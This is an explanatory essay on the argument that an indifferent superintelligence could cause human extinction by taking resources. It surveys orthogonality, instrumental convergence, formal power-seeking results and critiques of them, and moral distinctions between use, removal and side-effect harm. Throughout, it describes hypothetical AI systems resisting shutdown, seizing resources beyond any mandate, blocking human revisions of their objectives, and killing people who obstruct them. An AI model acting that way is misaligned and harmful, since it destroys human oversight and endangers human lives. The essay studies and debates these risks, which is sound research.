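# Why a superintelligence that is indifferent to humans might kill them while taking resources

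## The argument and the three ways of being harmed without being hated

Some researchers think that a superintelligence could cause human extinction without being hostile to people. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every cognitive task, including strategy and engineering. Suppose that such a system pursues a very large project and is indifferent to humans, meaning that its goals give no weight to their survival or welfare. The project needs matter and energy, and the nearest sources are the ones people need to survive. If the system takes enough from them, people die.

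No existing system is a superintelligence in this sense. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that once a machine was clever enough to improve on its own design, each improvement would help it make the next, until it had far surpassed human intelligence. He called this an "intelligence explosion", and Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues begin their account of the danger with it in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The argument about resources would also apply if machines reached the same level of capability slowly.

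### Goals, intelligence and power

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with something else. When a man runs for a bus to get to his daughter's recital, hearing her play is his final goal and catching the bus is an instrumental one. He would forget about the bus if a neighbour offered him a lift.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A route planner good enough to get an ambulance across a city at rush hour would serve a getaway driver equally well, and improving it would not change that. Caplan (2016), an economist and a sceptic about AI doom, answered a list of statements on the subject by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who did most to spread the argument. Yudkowsky's version of the thesis includes the claims that AIs are not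 automatically nice and that moral internalism is false. Moral internalism is roughly the view that anyone who really grasps that an act is wrong will feel some pull against doing it. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice and found the rest too full of jargon to judge. That agreement is enough for the argument to start, because the thesis is only about what is possible, not about which goals the systems people build will have.

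Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources. For example, one system might search for a proof of a theorem, another might design a malaria vaccine, and a third might make as many paperclips as it can. All three would get further with more computers and electricity, and all three would fail if someone switched them off halfway.

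Power-seeking means acquiring resources, influence or options because they help with many goals. For example, a system with a long calculation to finish is seeking power if it obtains the passwords to ten extra data centres in case it needs them, even if it ends up using only one.

The reach of instrumental convergence is open to dispute. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that resources, continued operation and freedom of action could become useful to a system that does not value them for themselves. But they think this depends on the system and its constraints, and they deny that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention. This seems right, because convergence is a tendency among agents that plan ahead towards demanding goals, and some agents do not plan this way.

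### How the argument developed

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early systematic version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). His example was a robot with a harmless goal, playing chess. He reasoned that, without special precautions, even this robot would resist being turned off and would try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, because more resources would let it play more and better chess.

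In the same year, Yudkowsky (2008) published a chapter in the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* that contains the best-known sentence in the debate: the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The sentence ends a passage about molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical technology for building things atom by atom. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI with this technology would not need robot armies or blackmail. It could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goals, and this would kill people unless it considered what would happen to them.

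The philosopher Nick Bostrom combined two ideas in *Superintelligence* (2014). Orthogonality means that a superintelligence might have a final goal that doesn't involve people, and instrumental convergence means that it would probably seek resources anyway. Bostrom then briefly gave three separate reasons why people might die. He wrote that humans might be a threat to such a system, that their bodies contain conveniently located atoms, and that they depend for their survival on many more resources nearby.

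Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, brought the argument to a general audience in September 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares gave a short version in the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), saying that if AIs do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". This version emphasizes the resources people live on rather than the atoms they are made of, and it needs a different reply from the earlier version.

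### The premises

An argument this short hides a lot. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the chains of reasoning from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, a long-running series in which AI researchers often appear. In 76 per cent of cases the reasoning rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They part ways over how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. The study covers one podcast and what its guests chose to say there, but it is a decent reason to write the steps out:

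1. The AI gives the survival and welfare of humans no weight.
2. More matter and energy would serve its goals better, up to and beyond everything within reach.
3. It is able to take that matter and energy, whatever humans do.
4. Taking them destroys what people need in order to live.
5. Nothing else makes it hold back.

If all five premises are true, people die. But each premise is open to doubt, and reasons to believe one are only weak reasons to believe the others.

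Orthogonality only makes Premise 1, that the AI gives humans no weight, possible. To argue that it is also likely, Soares points to how companies make AI systems. In his phrase, developers grow these systems rather than craft them. They understand the training process but have little idea what it has produced. He compares this to evolution. A taste for sugar and fat kept our ancestors healthy, but it led people to junk food once they had factories. Natural selection favored reproduction throughout human history, yet humans invented birth control.

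Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, objected that developers clearly have more control over GPT-5 than they had over GPT-3. Soares replied that a system would look better and better during training whether it cared about the right things or about odd things that happened to coincide with them, so we can't tell from the improvement which kind of system we have. He gives more weight to the failures, such as chatbots that encourage a user's delusions even though, if asked, they correctly say that such a person needs sleep.

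This is a sound objection to inferring good values from good behaviour, but it does not establish premise 1. The examples are of AI systems whose aims differ somewhat from the intended ones, and such aims may still include some concern for people. In the analogy with evolution, humans who use birth control mostly love the children they do have. Premise 1 requires that the AI give human survival no weight, or so little that it never changes a decision, and the analogy does not show this.

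Premise 2, about resources, depends on the system's goal. A system whose only goal is to keep one greenhouse at 20 degrees has little use for the material in the asteroid belt.

Premise 3 is close to what researchers call an AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems (those whose goals conflict with what their developers intended) gain effectively all power over human affairs without human consent. A takeover does not by itself involve killing anyone, since people could lose all say over the future and go on living.

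That is why premise 4, about what people need, has to be defended on its own. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that extinction requires a separate argument from disaster. People live in scattered places and in very different circumstances, and some might adapt to conditions that killed most others. Anyone defending premise 4 has to explain why nobody would adapt.

Premise 5 excludes trade, payment by an outside party, fear of retaliation, a mild preference for leaving things as they are, and any other reason for restraint that nobody has thought of yet. The premise is hard to prove because it is a claim that something is absent.

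### Use, removal and side effect

An indifferent AI could kill people in three ways. It could take what they need to live, as the premises describe, or take people themselves as a resource, as Yudkowsky's sentence describes. It could also kill them to keep them from interfering, a possibility often grouped with the other two. None of these involves hatred, but they otherwise have little in common.

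An AI causes use harm when it harms people because their bodies are an input to its plan. It causes removal harm when it harms people because they obstruct or threaten the plan. Side-effect harm contributes nothing to the plan, as when people die from the waste heat of the AI's factories.

We can tell the three kinds of harm apart by asking how the AI's plan would have gone if the victims had never existed. If the AI used their bodies as material, the plan would have gone slightly worse, because the AI would have had fewer atoms to use. If the AI killed them because they were in the way, the plan would have gone better. If they died from its waste heat, the plan would have gone the same.

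By this test, the sentence about atoms describes use harm. Killing people who might switch the system off or build a rival to it is removal harm. Only side-effect harm is strictly collateral, and it is the kind Soares named on the podcast.

Philosophers have long studied these distinctions, mostly through examples involving bombs and trolleys. Under the doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause a serious harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. In the standard pair of cases, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, a terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will, while a tactical bomber hits a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. Most people judge the two bombers differently even when the death toll is the same.

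It is hard to say exactly what the terror bomber intends. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, takes up a point from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett: the terror bomber needs the civilians only to *seem* dead until the enemy surrenders. His plan would have worked just as well if they had all been hiding in deep shelters, so perhaps he never intended their deaths. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, quote a similar case from Philippa Foot, in which cavers dynamite a fat man who is blocking their only way out, then claim that they wanted only to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him.

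The same puzzle arises for an AI that takes people apart for their carbon. Their deaths don't help the AI, since its plan would work just as well if people could somehow give up their atoms and go on living. On a narrow view of intention, the deaths would therefore count as a side effect, and the difference between Yudkowsky's sentence and Soares's would disappear.

Warren Quinn's *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989) avoids this problem by asking whether the agent deliberately affects the victim, rather than whether the agent intends the harm. In what Quinn called direct agency, the agent deliberately involves people to further a plan, and that involvement harms them, whether or not the harm itself is useful to the agent. In indirect agency, the agent intends nothing for the victims, or what the agent intends for them is not what harms them. The AI that harvests carbon from people's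 bodies harms them through direct agency, while the AI whose factories overheat the planet harms them through indirect agency. Quinn thought direct agency was harder to justify because it offensively presumes that the victim is available for the agent's purposes.

Direct agency itself has two kinds, and the terms for them are also usually credited to Quinn. Opportunistic agency exploits the victim's presence, and eliminative agency removes a difficulty that the victim presents. Use harm corresponds to opportunistic agency, removal harm to eliminative agency, and side-effect harm to indirect agency. According to Walen (2017), in *Eliminative Killing and the Targeting of Noncombatants*, the standard view in the ethics of war is that eliminative killing is easier to justify than opportunistic killing.

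The boundaries between these categories are not perfectly sharp. Fischer and colleagues imagine a man who tells a small lie to get an acquaintance out of the library so that he can ask a woman on a date in private. A drunk driver then kills the acquaintance on the road. Quinn's definition appears to make this direct harmful agency, which is hard to accept. In a related AI case, a system moves people out of a region to build there and leaves them somewhere without food. Their starvation, unlike their removal, does not serve the plan. It seems best to call this removal harm, because the system acted on those people to get rid of them, but someone could reasonably disagree.

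These categories matter for a human agent because they affect what is permissible. An indifferent AI would not care what is permissible, and it would be a mistake to take comfort from the milder moral verdict on side effects. That verdict requires the good achieved to be in proportion to the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also endorses Michael Walzer's view that the agent must accept extra risk, or give up some benefit, to keep the harm small. An agent that gives people no weight would meet neither condition.

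The categories matter here for a more practical reason, which is that each kind of harm stops under different conditions.

Use harm, in which an AI kills people for the material in their bodies, doesn't occur when bodies aren't worth processing. Eight billion people weigh roughly 400 billion kilograms, less than a ten-trillionth of the mass of the Earth, so their bodies would matter to an AI's plans only if it were very thorough or very short of material. The famous sentence about atoms is therefore a rather poor guide to why people would die. Still, a system that wanted every atom would eventually use human bodies too.

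Removal harm stops when people can no longer get in the way, or when killing them would be more trouble than tolerating them. It is most likely early on, while humans can still shut the AI down or launch missiles. An AI with an overwhelming lead would have less reason to kill them. Being weak therefore gives people some protection, as does a credible promise not to interfere.

Neither helps against side-effect harm, which gets worse as the AI's industry grows. The heat would kill people whether they had surrendered completely or were still fighting. This harm stops if the AI gets its materials somewhere else, or keeps Earth's temperature, air and sunlight within the range that people can survive. The AI gains nothing from these deaths, so a fairly small reason to avoid them might be enough if avoiding them takes few resources.

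## Why an agent would alter places it does not care about

An agent may alter a place it does not care about because it can use something there for another purpose. Most people don't care about the gravel at the bottom of a distant river, and they never disturb it. A builder who needs concrete may care no more about the gravel than they do, but he digs it up to use elsewhere. Several researchers have modeled this idea mathematically, and their models help show what must be true of an agent and its environment before an agent indifferent to a place will alter it.

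### A universe of separate regions

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) imagine a universe made up of regions, each in some state. At every step the agent chooses one action per region, and the region's next state depends only on that action and its current state. The agent also has a pool of resources to divide among the regions. Some actions require resources, and an action may use them up, give them back or produce new ones. Resources include matter and energy, but also techniques, such as one for turning ore into steel, and whatever the agent needs to reach a distant region.

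The agent gives each region a score and adds the scores up:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here s₁ is the state of the first region, and so on. Only the final state of the universe counts, and the agent picks a plan that makes the total as high as possible. It is indifferent to a region if its score for that region is the same whatever state the region ends up in. An agent that is indifferent to the region where people live would give it the same score whether it held a city or bare rock.

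The proofs rely on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch, a series of actions in one region that returns everything it uses and also produces something new. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make and later return that energy.

According to the first theorem, if a cheap lunch is available in a region the agent is indifferent to, and the agent can spare the resources it requires, then at least one of the agent's best plans produces resources there. Adding the lunch to a plan cannot make the plan worse for the agent, because the agent gets back at least the resources it uses and doesn't mind what happens to the region. But if the agent has no use for what it gains, a plan that leaves the region alone is just as good.

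The second theorem breaks this tie. Let u be the best score the agent can get from all the other regions without taking anything from this one. If a cheap lunch here would supply the resources for a plan that scores more than u elsewhere, then every best plan takes resources from this region. This is because the region itself adds the same fixed score to every plan, and a plan that leaves it alone scores at most u elsewhere, so its total is lower than that of the plan using the cheap lunch.

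A third theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the region. The state of the region can change the agent's total score by at most some amount Δ. If taking the region's resources would raise the agent's score elsewhere by more than Δ, the agent still takes them. A little concern for people therefore does not guarantee their safety if their region contains enough of what the agent needs.

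This argument holds only if the resources are more useful to the agent than what it uses up in extracting them, as *New paper*, a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), states. In the theorems, this condition is part of the definition of a "cheap lunch". Real projects take time, but delay doesn't matter to the agent in the model because only the final state counts. A mine that took ten thousand years to yield more than it used up would still meet the condition. The condition is therefore easier for this agent to meet than for one that wanted results soon.

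The theorems guarantee only that the agent takes *something* from the region, which could be as little as one barrel of oil. To argue for the stronger claim that the agent would strip the region, Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy model called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is a 0, a 1 or an X, which marks a spent bit. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. Flipping a 0 to a 1, or a 1 to a 0, uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

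Suppose an agent cares about region A, which reads 0000, and is indifferent to region H, which reads 1011. If it leaves H alone, it must burn two bits in A to flip the other two, leaving two 1s. If it burns all four bits in H, it can flip all four in A. In general, as long as the other regions contain at least as many 0s as H has bits, every best plan burns all the bits in H or all but one.

An agent that cares about H does not necessarily help its residents. If the agent also wants 1s in H, it turns some of the bits there into 1s and burns the rest, leaving at most one 0. Residents who valued the pattern 1011 for its own sake could lose it whether or not the agent cares about H.

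In the Bit Universe, burning a bit takes no resources, and the example assumes that plenty of 0s are left to flip. Elsewhere, extraction usually takes more resources as the easy deposits run out, and an agent would stop when extracting the next tonne took more than the tonne was worth. How much of the human region survives depends on where that point lies, and on whether the agent ever has all the resources its goal requires.

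Benson-Tilsen and Soares think an agent would have good reason to strip the Earth of its resources. They estimate that each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on it holds about 100 million joules of chemical energy on average. They were replying to Frank Tipler, who had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that even though the asteroid belt offers more, an agent would leave the Earth's resources alone only if taking them used up more than it gained.

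This reply works in the model, where the agent can act in every region at once. A real agent with a limited fleet of machines would presumably go to the richest places first, which would delay its arrival on Earth but not prevent it. It would probably come for the sunlight, which is worth far more than the living matter over any long period. The living matter on a square metre holds only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight.

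### Other agents in the model

In this model, people are only part of the region they live in. The agent predicts how they will respond to each of its actions, just as it might predict how a river will respond to a dam. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model can handle other agents only if the main agent has some general way of predicting the results of its actions, whether or not anyone lives in the region.

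People in the model can still resist. If they would wreck the mining equipment, so that the mine would use more resources than it yields, the theorems no longer apply to it. But the model confines resistance to the region itself, because events in one region cannot change the state of another and the agent can lose only the resources it commits to a region. The residents could sink the ships the agent sends, but they could not attack the port the ships came from. The model therefore cannot represent a threat to retaliate elsewhere, nor can people in one region find out how the agent treated another and refuse to deal with the agent.

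In the model, trade is another way for the agent to get resources out of a region. Some earlier writers, including Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall, had argued that intelligent machines would behave ethically because cooperation and trade would benefit them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that the agent would trade only as long as trade brought in more resources than force. They accept that trade might be the easiest option for a machine that was not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. But they think an agent with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for it to do as it likes, would take what it wanted.

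That conclusion depends on how much the model's user assumes trade and seizure would each yield, since the mathematics doesn't determine which is larger. Someone who believes that people could greatly reduce what the agent would gain from seizure can accept every theorem and still expect it to trade.

Because the model treats regions as independent, a factory in one region cannot warm the air in the next. The model therefore covers deaths that result when an agent strips resources from the place where people live, but not deaths from pollution or waste heat that spreads from elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that independent regions are not entirely realistic, since physical space has no such boundaries.

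### Leaving something out of the objective

A different approach starts from an objective that omits something people care about, and does not use regions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell stated the idea informally in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), writing that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

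The word "often" is needed because an optimiser has a reason to change an omitted variable only if doing so helps with the variables in its objective. A chess program's objective omits the weather, for example, but changing the weather would not help the program win. When changing an omitted variable does help, the usual reason is that it draws on the same limited supply as the variables in the objective.

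In a simple example, an agent wants to make x as large as possible, people need y, and x + y can be at most 100. The agent is indifferent to y, but it sets x to 100 and y to 0 because every unit of y is a unit that could have gone to x.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version. In its model, a human cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. A single constraint limits what is possible, so raising any attribute leaves less room for the others. Each attribute also has a floor below which it cannot fall. The first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed room to raise one in its objective,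 so it would not yet have reached its best state.

The paper's main example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four quantities can sum to at most 100, so the best outcome for the designer is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue plus engagement will push those two to about 7.1 and the other two to zero, for a total of about 14. If diversity and well-being start out high, the total rises at first, which might convince the designer that all is well, but then it levels off and falls.

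Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that reaching a floor is not always a disaster. Their second theorem identifies when optimising an incomplete objective is certain to make the human arbitrarily badly off. Two conditions must hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, the floor of at least one omitted attribute must be low enough. The second condition is easy to believe for human survival, since the amount of food or breathable air can fall to zero.

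The assumption of a shared constraint is more doubtful. In this model, more of any attribute always leaves less room for the others. But many things that people value would probably use almost none of an AI's resources, so it would have no reason to reduce them. Human lives do use land, sunlight and water, so they would take up some of the shared resources. How much they would take up depends on physics and can't be derived from the theorem.

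So far, the agent has given y no weight. Suppose instead that it cares about y a little and maximises x + w log y, where w is a small positive number and log is the natural logarithm. Moving one unit from x to y lowers x by 1 and raises w log y by about w/y, which shrinks as y grows. The agent keeps moving units until w/y equals 1, so exactly w units of y remain. The table compares this agent with some others, for budgets of 100 and a million.

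| What the agent maximises | y that survives, budget 100 | y that survives, budget 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0 |
| x + 0.5y | 0 | 0 |
| x + 0.5 log y | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x + 5 log y | 5 | 5 |
| log x + 0.01 log y | 0.99 | 9,901 |

The agent in the second row cares about y half as much as it cares about x, but it still leaves no y. A unit of x is always worth more to it than a unit of y, however little y is left. The agents in the next two rows keep some y. The logarithm falls without limit as y approaches zero, so no gain in x could make up for losing all of it.

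Even then, people may not survive. If they need 3 units to stay alive, the agent with a weight of 0.5 leaves them too little, and would leave them no more with a budget ten thousand times larger. The last agent has the smallest weight in the table, but it also gets less and less from each extra unit of x, so y grows with the budget. Whether a little concern is enough depends on the form of that concern, how much people need, and whether the agent values additional units of everything else less as it gets more.

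Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two ways to avoid this problem. The robot could hold every omitted attribute constant, although it is hard to design a side-effect penalty that makes it do so. Or the human could keep revising the objective as the world changes. They prove that revision can guarantee steady improvement if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. The robot must also let people make the revisions. A superintelligence with a head start might well act too quickly and block the revisions.

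An objective can also go wrong by including something it shouldn't. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the training signal gives a small reward for reaching an instrumental goal, when it should reward only the final goal. Reaching the final goal brings a large reward, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The best policy under the faulty signal is therefore to stay at the instrumental goal forever. An agent like this would gather resources even if it had no use for them, so the cost condition in the region model would no longer restrain it in the same way.

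### Keeping options open

The results so far describe what an agent would do if its goals met certain conditions, but they don't show how many possible goals meet those conditions. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to work out which actions are best for most goals.

They worked with Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. A Markov decision process is a set of states with actions that lead from one to another. A reward function assigns each state a number, its reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. A reward that comes one step later counts for γ times as much, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that does at least as well by this measure as any other rule.

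Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve its goals from there, taken over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

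In the main example, an agent at a junction can shut itself down for good or enter the left or right room, each of which has two positions. It can stay in either position in the right room, but in only one in the left room. If each state gets a random reward between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A position in the right room has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. The position in the left room where the agent can stay falls in between, at about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

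One way to make sense of "most" goals is to take a reward function and shuffle it, giving the same numbers to different states. Suppose one door leads to shutdown and another leads to a hallway with nine rooms, and the agent can stay in any of them forever. A patient agent will head for the best of the ten places. If we shuffle ten different rewards among them in every possible way, shutdown is best in one case in ten. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) restates the general theorem. If two actions lead to parts of the world that the agent can't reach otherwise, and the first part contains a relabelled copy of the second, then the first action is optimal for at least as many shuffles as the second.

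The theorem is about options, not matter or energy. Turner and colleagues suggested that agents who care almost as much about distant rewards as about near ones would also accumulate resources at others' expense, but they did not prove this, and Thorstad quotes it as a conjecture. They also used optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents, and left extending the theory to systems that people actually train for future work.

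### From useful to pursued

The philosopher Thorstad thinks that arguments from instrumental convergence conflate three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents with many different goals would pursue power, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe requires the third claim. Thorstad agrees that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

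This is a good objection to the idea that almost any capable agent would be dangerous, but a weaker objection to the argument about indifference, because an indifferent agent lacks exactly the reasons Thorstad gives for not robbing the bank. If it could take the money at no risk, it would need little reason to do so beyond the money being useful. The disagreement then returns to whether anyone would build a system with so little concern for people.

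Thorstad doubts that misalignment would be this severe. He argues that a system that cared slightly too much about green tea would be misaligned but not a threat. Catastrophe requires a system that cares far too little about disempowering people, or wants something else so much that it outweighs the harm to them. He accepts that developers sometimes reward the wrong thing and that goals learned in training can carry over badly to new situations. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys went on collecting keys and ignored the chests. But this was a very simple system, and he thinks modern language models understand far better what people want. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible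 moral reasons.

That exchange is weak evidence because a model's account of what it would do may differ from what it does during a task, as with the chatbots that encourage users' delusions. Still, Thorstad is right that the examples of goals gone wrong fall far short of indifference to whether anyone lives.

His criticism of the counting argument is stronger. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In each state it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for at least as many shuffles as any alternative. If a hundred sheep-counting rooms replace the single shutdown state in the hallway example, the best place is in Dreamland in about 92 per cent of shuffles.

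We should not expect real agents to be so easy to distract, because a sensible agent would see that the rooms in Dreamland are all much the same and treat them as one. But if that is the right response, counting states is not a good guide to what agents would do, in Dreamland or at the original junction. The result depends too heavily on how the modeler divides the world into states.

Thorstad also questions whether the shuffles are relevant to real agents. A person who values helping an old lady across the street could in principle have had the opposite values and preferred to rob her. But upbringing and moral learning made those values unlikely, so it doesn't follow that the person was lucky to avoid them. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more ways to have terrible values without making any of them more probable. Similarly, the share of possible reward functions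 that favour avoiding shutdown is not the probability that a training process will produce one of them.

Both criticisms weaken the claim that power-seeking is the default for trained systems. They don't affect the second theorem of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, which applies to any single agent that has a use for a region's resources, is indifferent to the region itself, and can extract the resources while using up few of its own. Because the theorem doesn't count goals, it avoids the counting problem, but it also can't be used to estimate how likely such an agent is.

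The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has made two related objections. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) quotes a passage in which he notes that if "power" simply means the ability to pursue one's ends without cost, then power is obviously useful and the claim is uninteresting. Thorstad reports Gallow's second objection, that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. That seems true of some options, but an agent that cares only about computation may have little use for the options that depend on people.

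### A partial defence

Tarsney tries to keep what is right in the idea of instrumental convergence without relying on regions or on rewards that add up over time. He represents an agent's future as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in a set of possible outcomes. At each point in the tree, the agent has a range of lotteries to choose from, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. The agent always chooses the lottery with the highest expected utility. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, he draws its utility function at random, favouring no outcome in advance and ruling out only indifference among all outcomes.

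On this approach, one position gives more power than another if it offers a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose a position that offers every lottery the alternative does and some others. If that position extends the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. Extra money, energy or computing power might have roughly this effect, though Tarsney warns that treating them this way involves quite a bit of idealisation.

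Gallow's complaint that such results are trivial is partly fair, and Tarsney agrees that the proofs are fairly elementary. A more serious problem is that real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose.

His proof compares two kinds of control. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can either eliminate one, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise the probability of one to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that is happy with anything except one terrible outcome does better by eliminating that outcome. An agent that wants one outcome and dislikes the rest does better by raising its probability to 1/4, since eliminating another outcome would raise it only to 1/9. Which option is better depends on the agent's goals, so if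 we don't know them, we can't predict its choice by asking which option gives it more power.

An important exception, however, is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. It is at least as good as any other position for every agent in the model, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may predict a good deal about an agent with a real chance of gaining such power, unless the agent already expects to do very well without trying or would lose a lot by trying. In a world of many competing agents, where grabbing power is dangerous and means giving up other things worth having, instrumental convergence may predict very little.

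This limit is similar to the region model's. Both results are most informative about an agent so far ahead of everyone else that it can safely treat them as part of its environment. Neither shows that such an agent will exist. Tarsney also leaves open whether its goals would be even roughly random, and he allows that an agent might be averse to seeking power.

He also does not assume that one agent's gain in power is another's loss. If several people are ordering a pizza and each will accept whatever anyone else suggests, then each has absolute power over the toppings. But an agent that takes sunlight does leave less for others, because a solar panel shades the wheat underneath it.

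## Whether an agent would want all the resources

An agent that has a use for extra sunlight may still stop taking it at some point, depending on how much it values the last portion and what it would risk by taking it. The argument that such an agent would cause human extinction works only if the agent never stops, or stops only after taking more than humans can survive losing.

### What the last billionth is worth

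Let r be the share of the Sun's light that an agent captures, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. Here are three simple goals that turn r into a score, U:

- **Linear:** U = r. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has roughly this goal, if every paperclip takes the same amount of energy.
- **Saturating:** U = r/(r + k). The score climbs quickly, reaches one half when r equals k, and then flattens out just below 1.
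- **Fixed target:** U = 1 if r is at least k, and 0 otherwise.

In the table, k is a millionth of the Sun's light.

| Goal | Score with a thousandth of the light | Score with all of it | What the last billionth adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.001 | 1 | 10⁻⁹ |
| Saturating | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Fixed target | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Yudkowsky (2024) puts the Earth's share of the Sun's light at 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, so a billionth of the Sun's light is about twice what reaches the Earth.

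The saturating agent gets almost everything it wants from a thousandth of the light. But it will still take the rest if doing so has no downside, because a gain of 10⁻¹⁵ is more than zero. Its goal is bounded, meaning its score has a ceiling, but the agent never reaches that ceiling and so always prefers a little more.

Such a small gain is easier to outweigh, though. Suppose taking the last billionth of the resources carried a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing everything. The linear agent would take it, because its gain is a thousand times larger than the expected loss. For the saturating agent, that ratio is reversed, so it would hold back.

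Only the fixed-target agent has no use at all for the last billionth. But its target, a millionth of the Sun's light, is about 2,200 times what the Earth receives. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their book, that an AI that wanted only a few solar systems' worth of resources would still start on Earth, and that the most direct way for it to reach the others would be to use up what is here. So premise 2, that more resources would always serve the AI's goals better, is stronger than the argument needs, because a limited goal protects people only if the limit is low.

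### Why a fixed target might not stop an agent

Even an agent with a modest target may keep taking resources if it is unsure whether it has met that target. Bostrom imagined an AI with the goal of making one million paperclips. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) reports his argument that the AI could never be completely sure it had succeeded, since it might have miscounted, so it would make more paperclips to be safe. If the goal were exactly one million, the AI would instead turn matter into computers and use them to keep checking the count.

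Suppose that each inspection misses a faulty paperclip one time in a thousand, and that the AI fixes any fault it finds. After n independent inspections, the chance that a given fault remains is 0.001ⁿ. Ten inspections reduce it to 10⁻³⁰, and an eleventh would reduce it further. Uncertainty therefore turns the fixed target into a saturating goal, because the AI maximises the probability of having met the target, and that probability rises with resources more and more slowly but never quite reaches 1.

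Yudkowsky and Soares add that an agent might want to protect what it has achieved. An AI whose only goal was to paint a particular car red could spend extra energy making sure the car was red, then build defences to stop anyone from ever painting it blue. If it cared about the distant future, it might even prepare for aliens who could arrive millions of years from now.

They also think that an AI will have a messy collection of goals, and that if even one of them can never be fully satisfied, the AI will always want more resources. For example, a diver wants only so much oxygen, but if she also wants to improve the world, she will always have a use for more resources.

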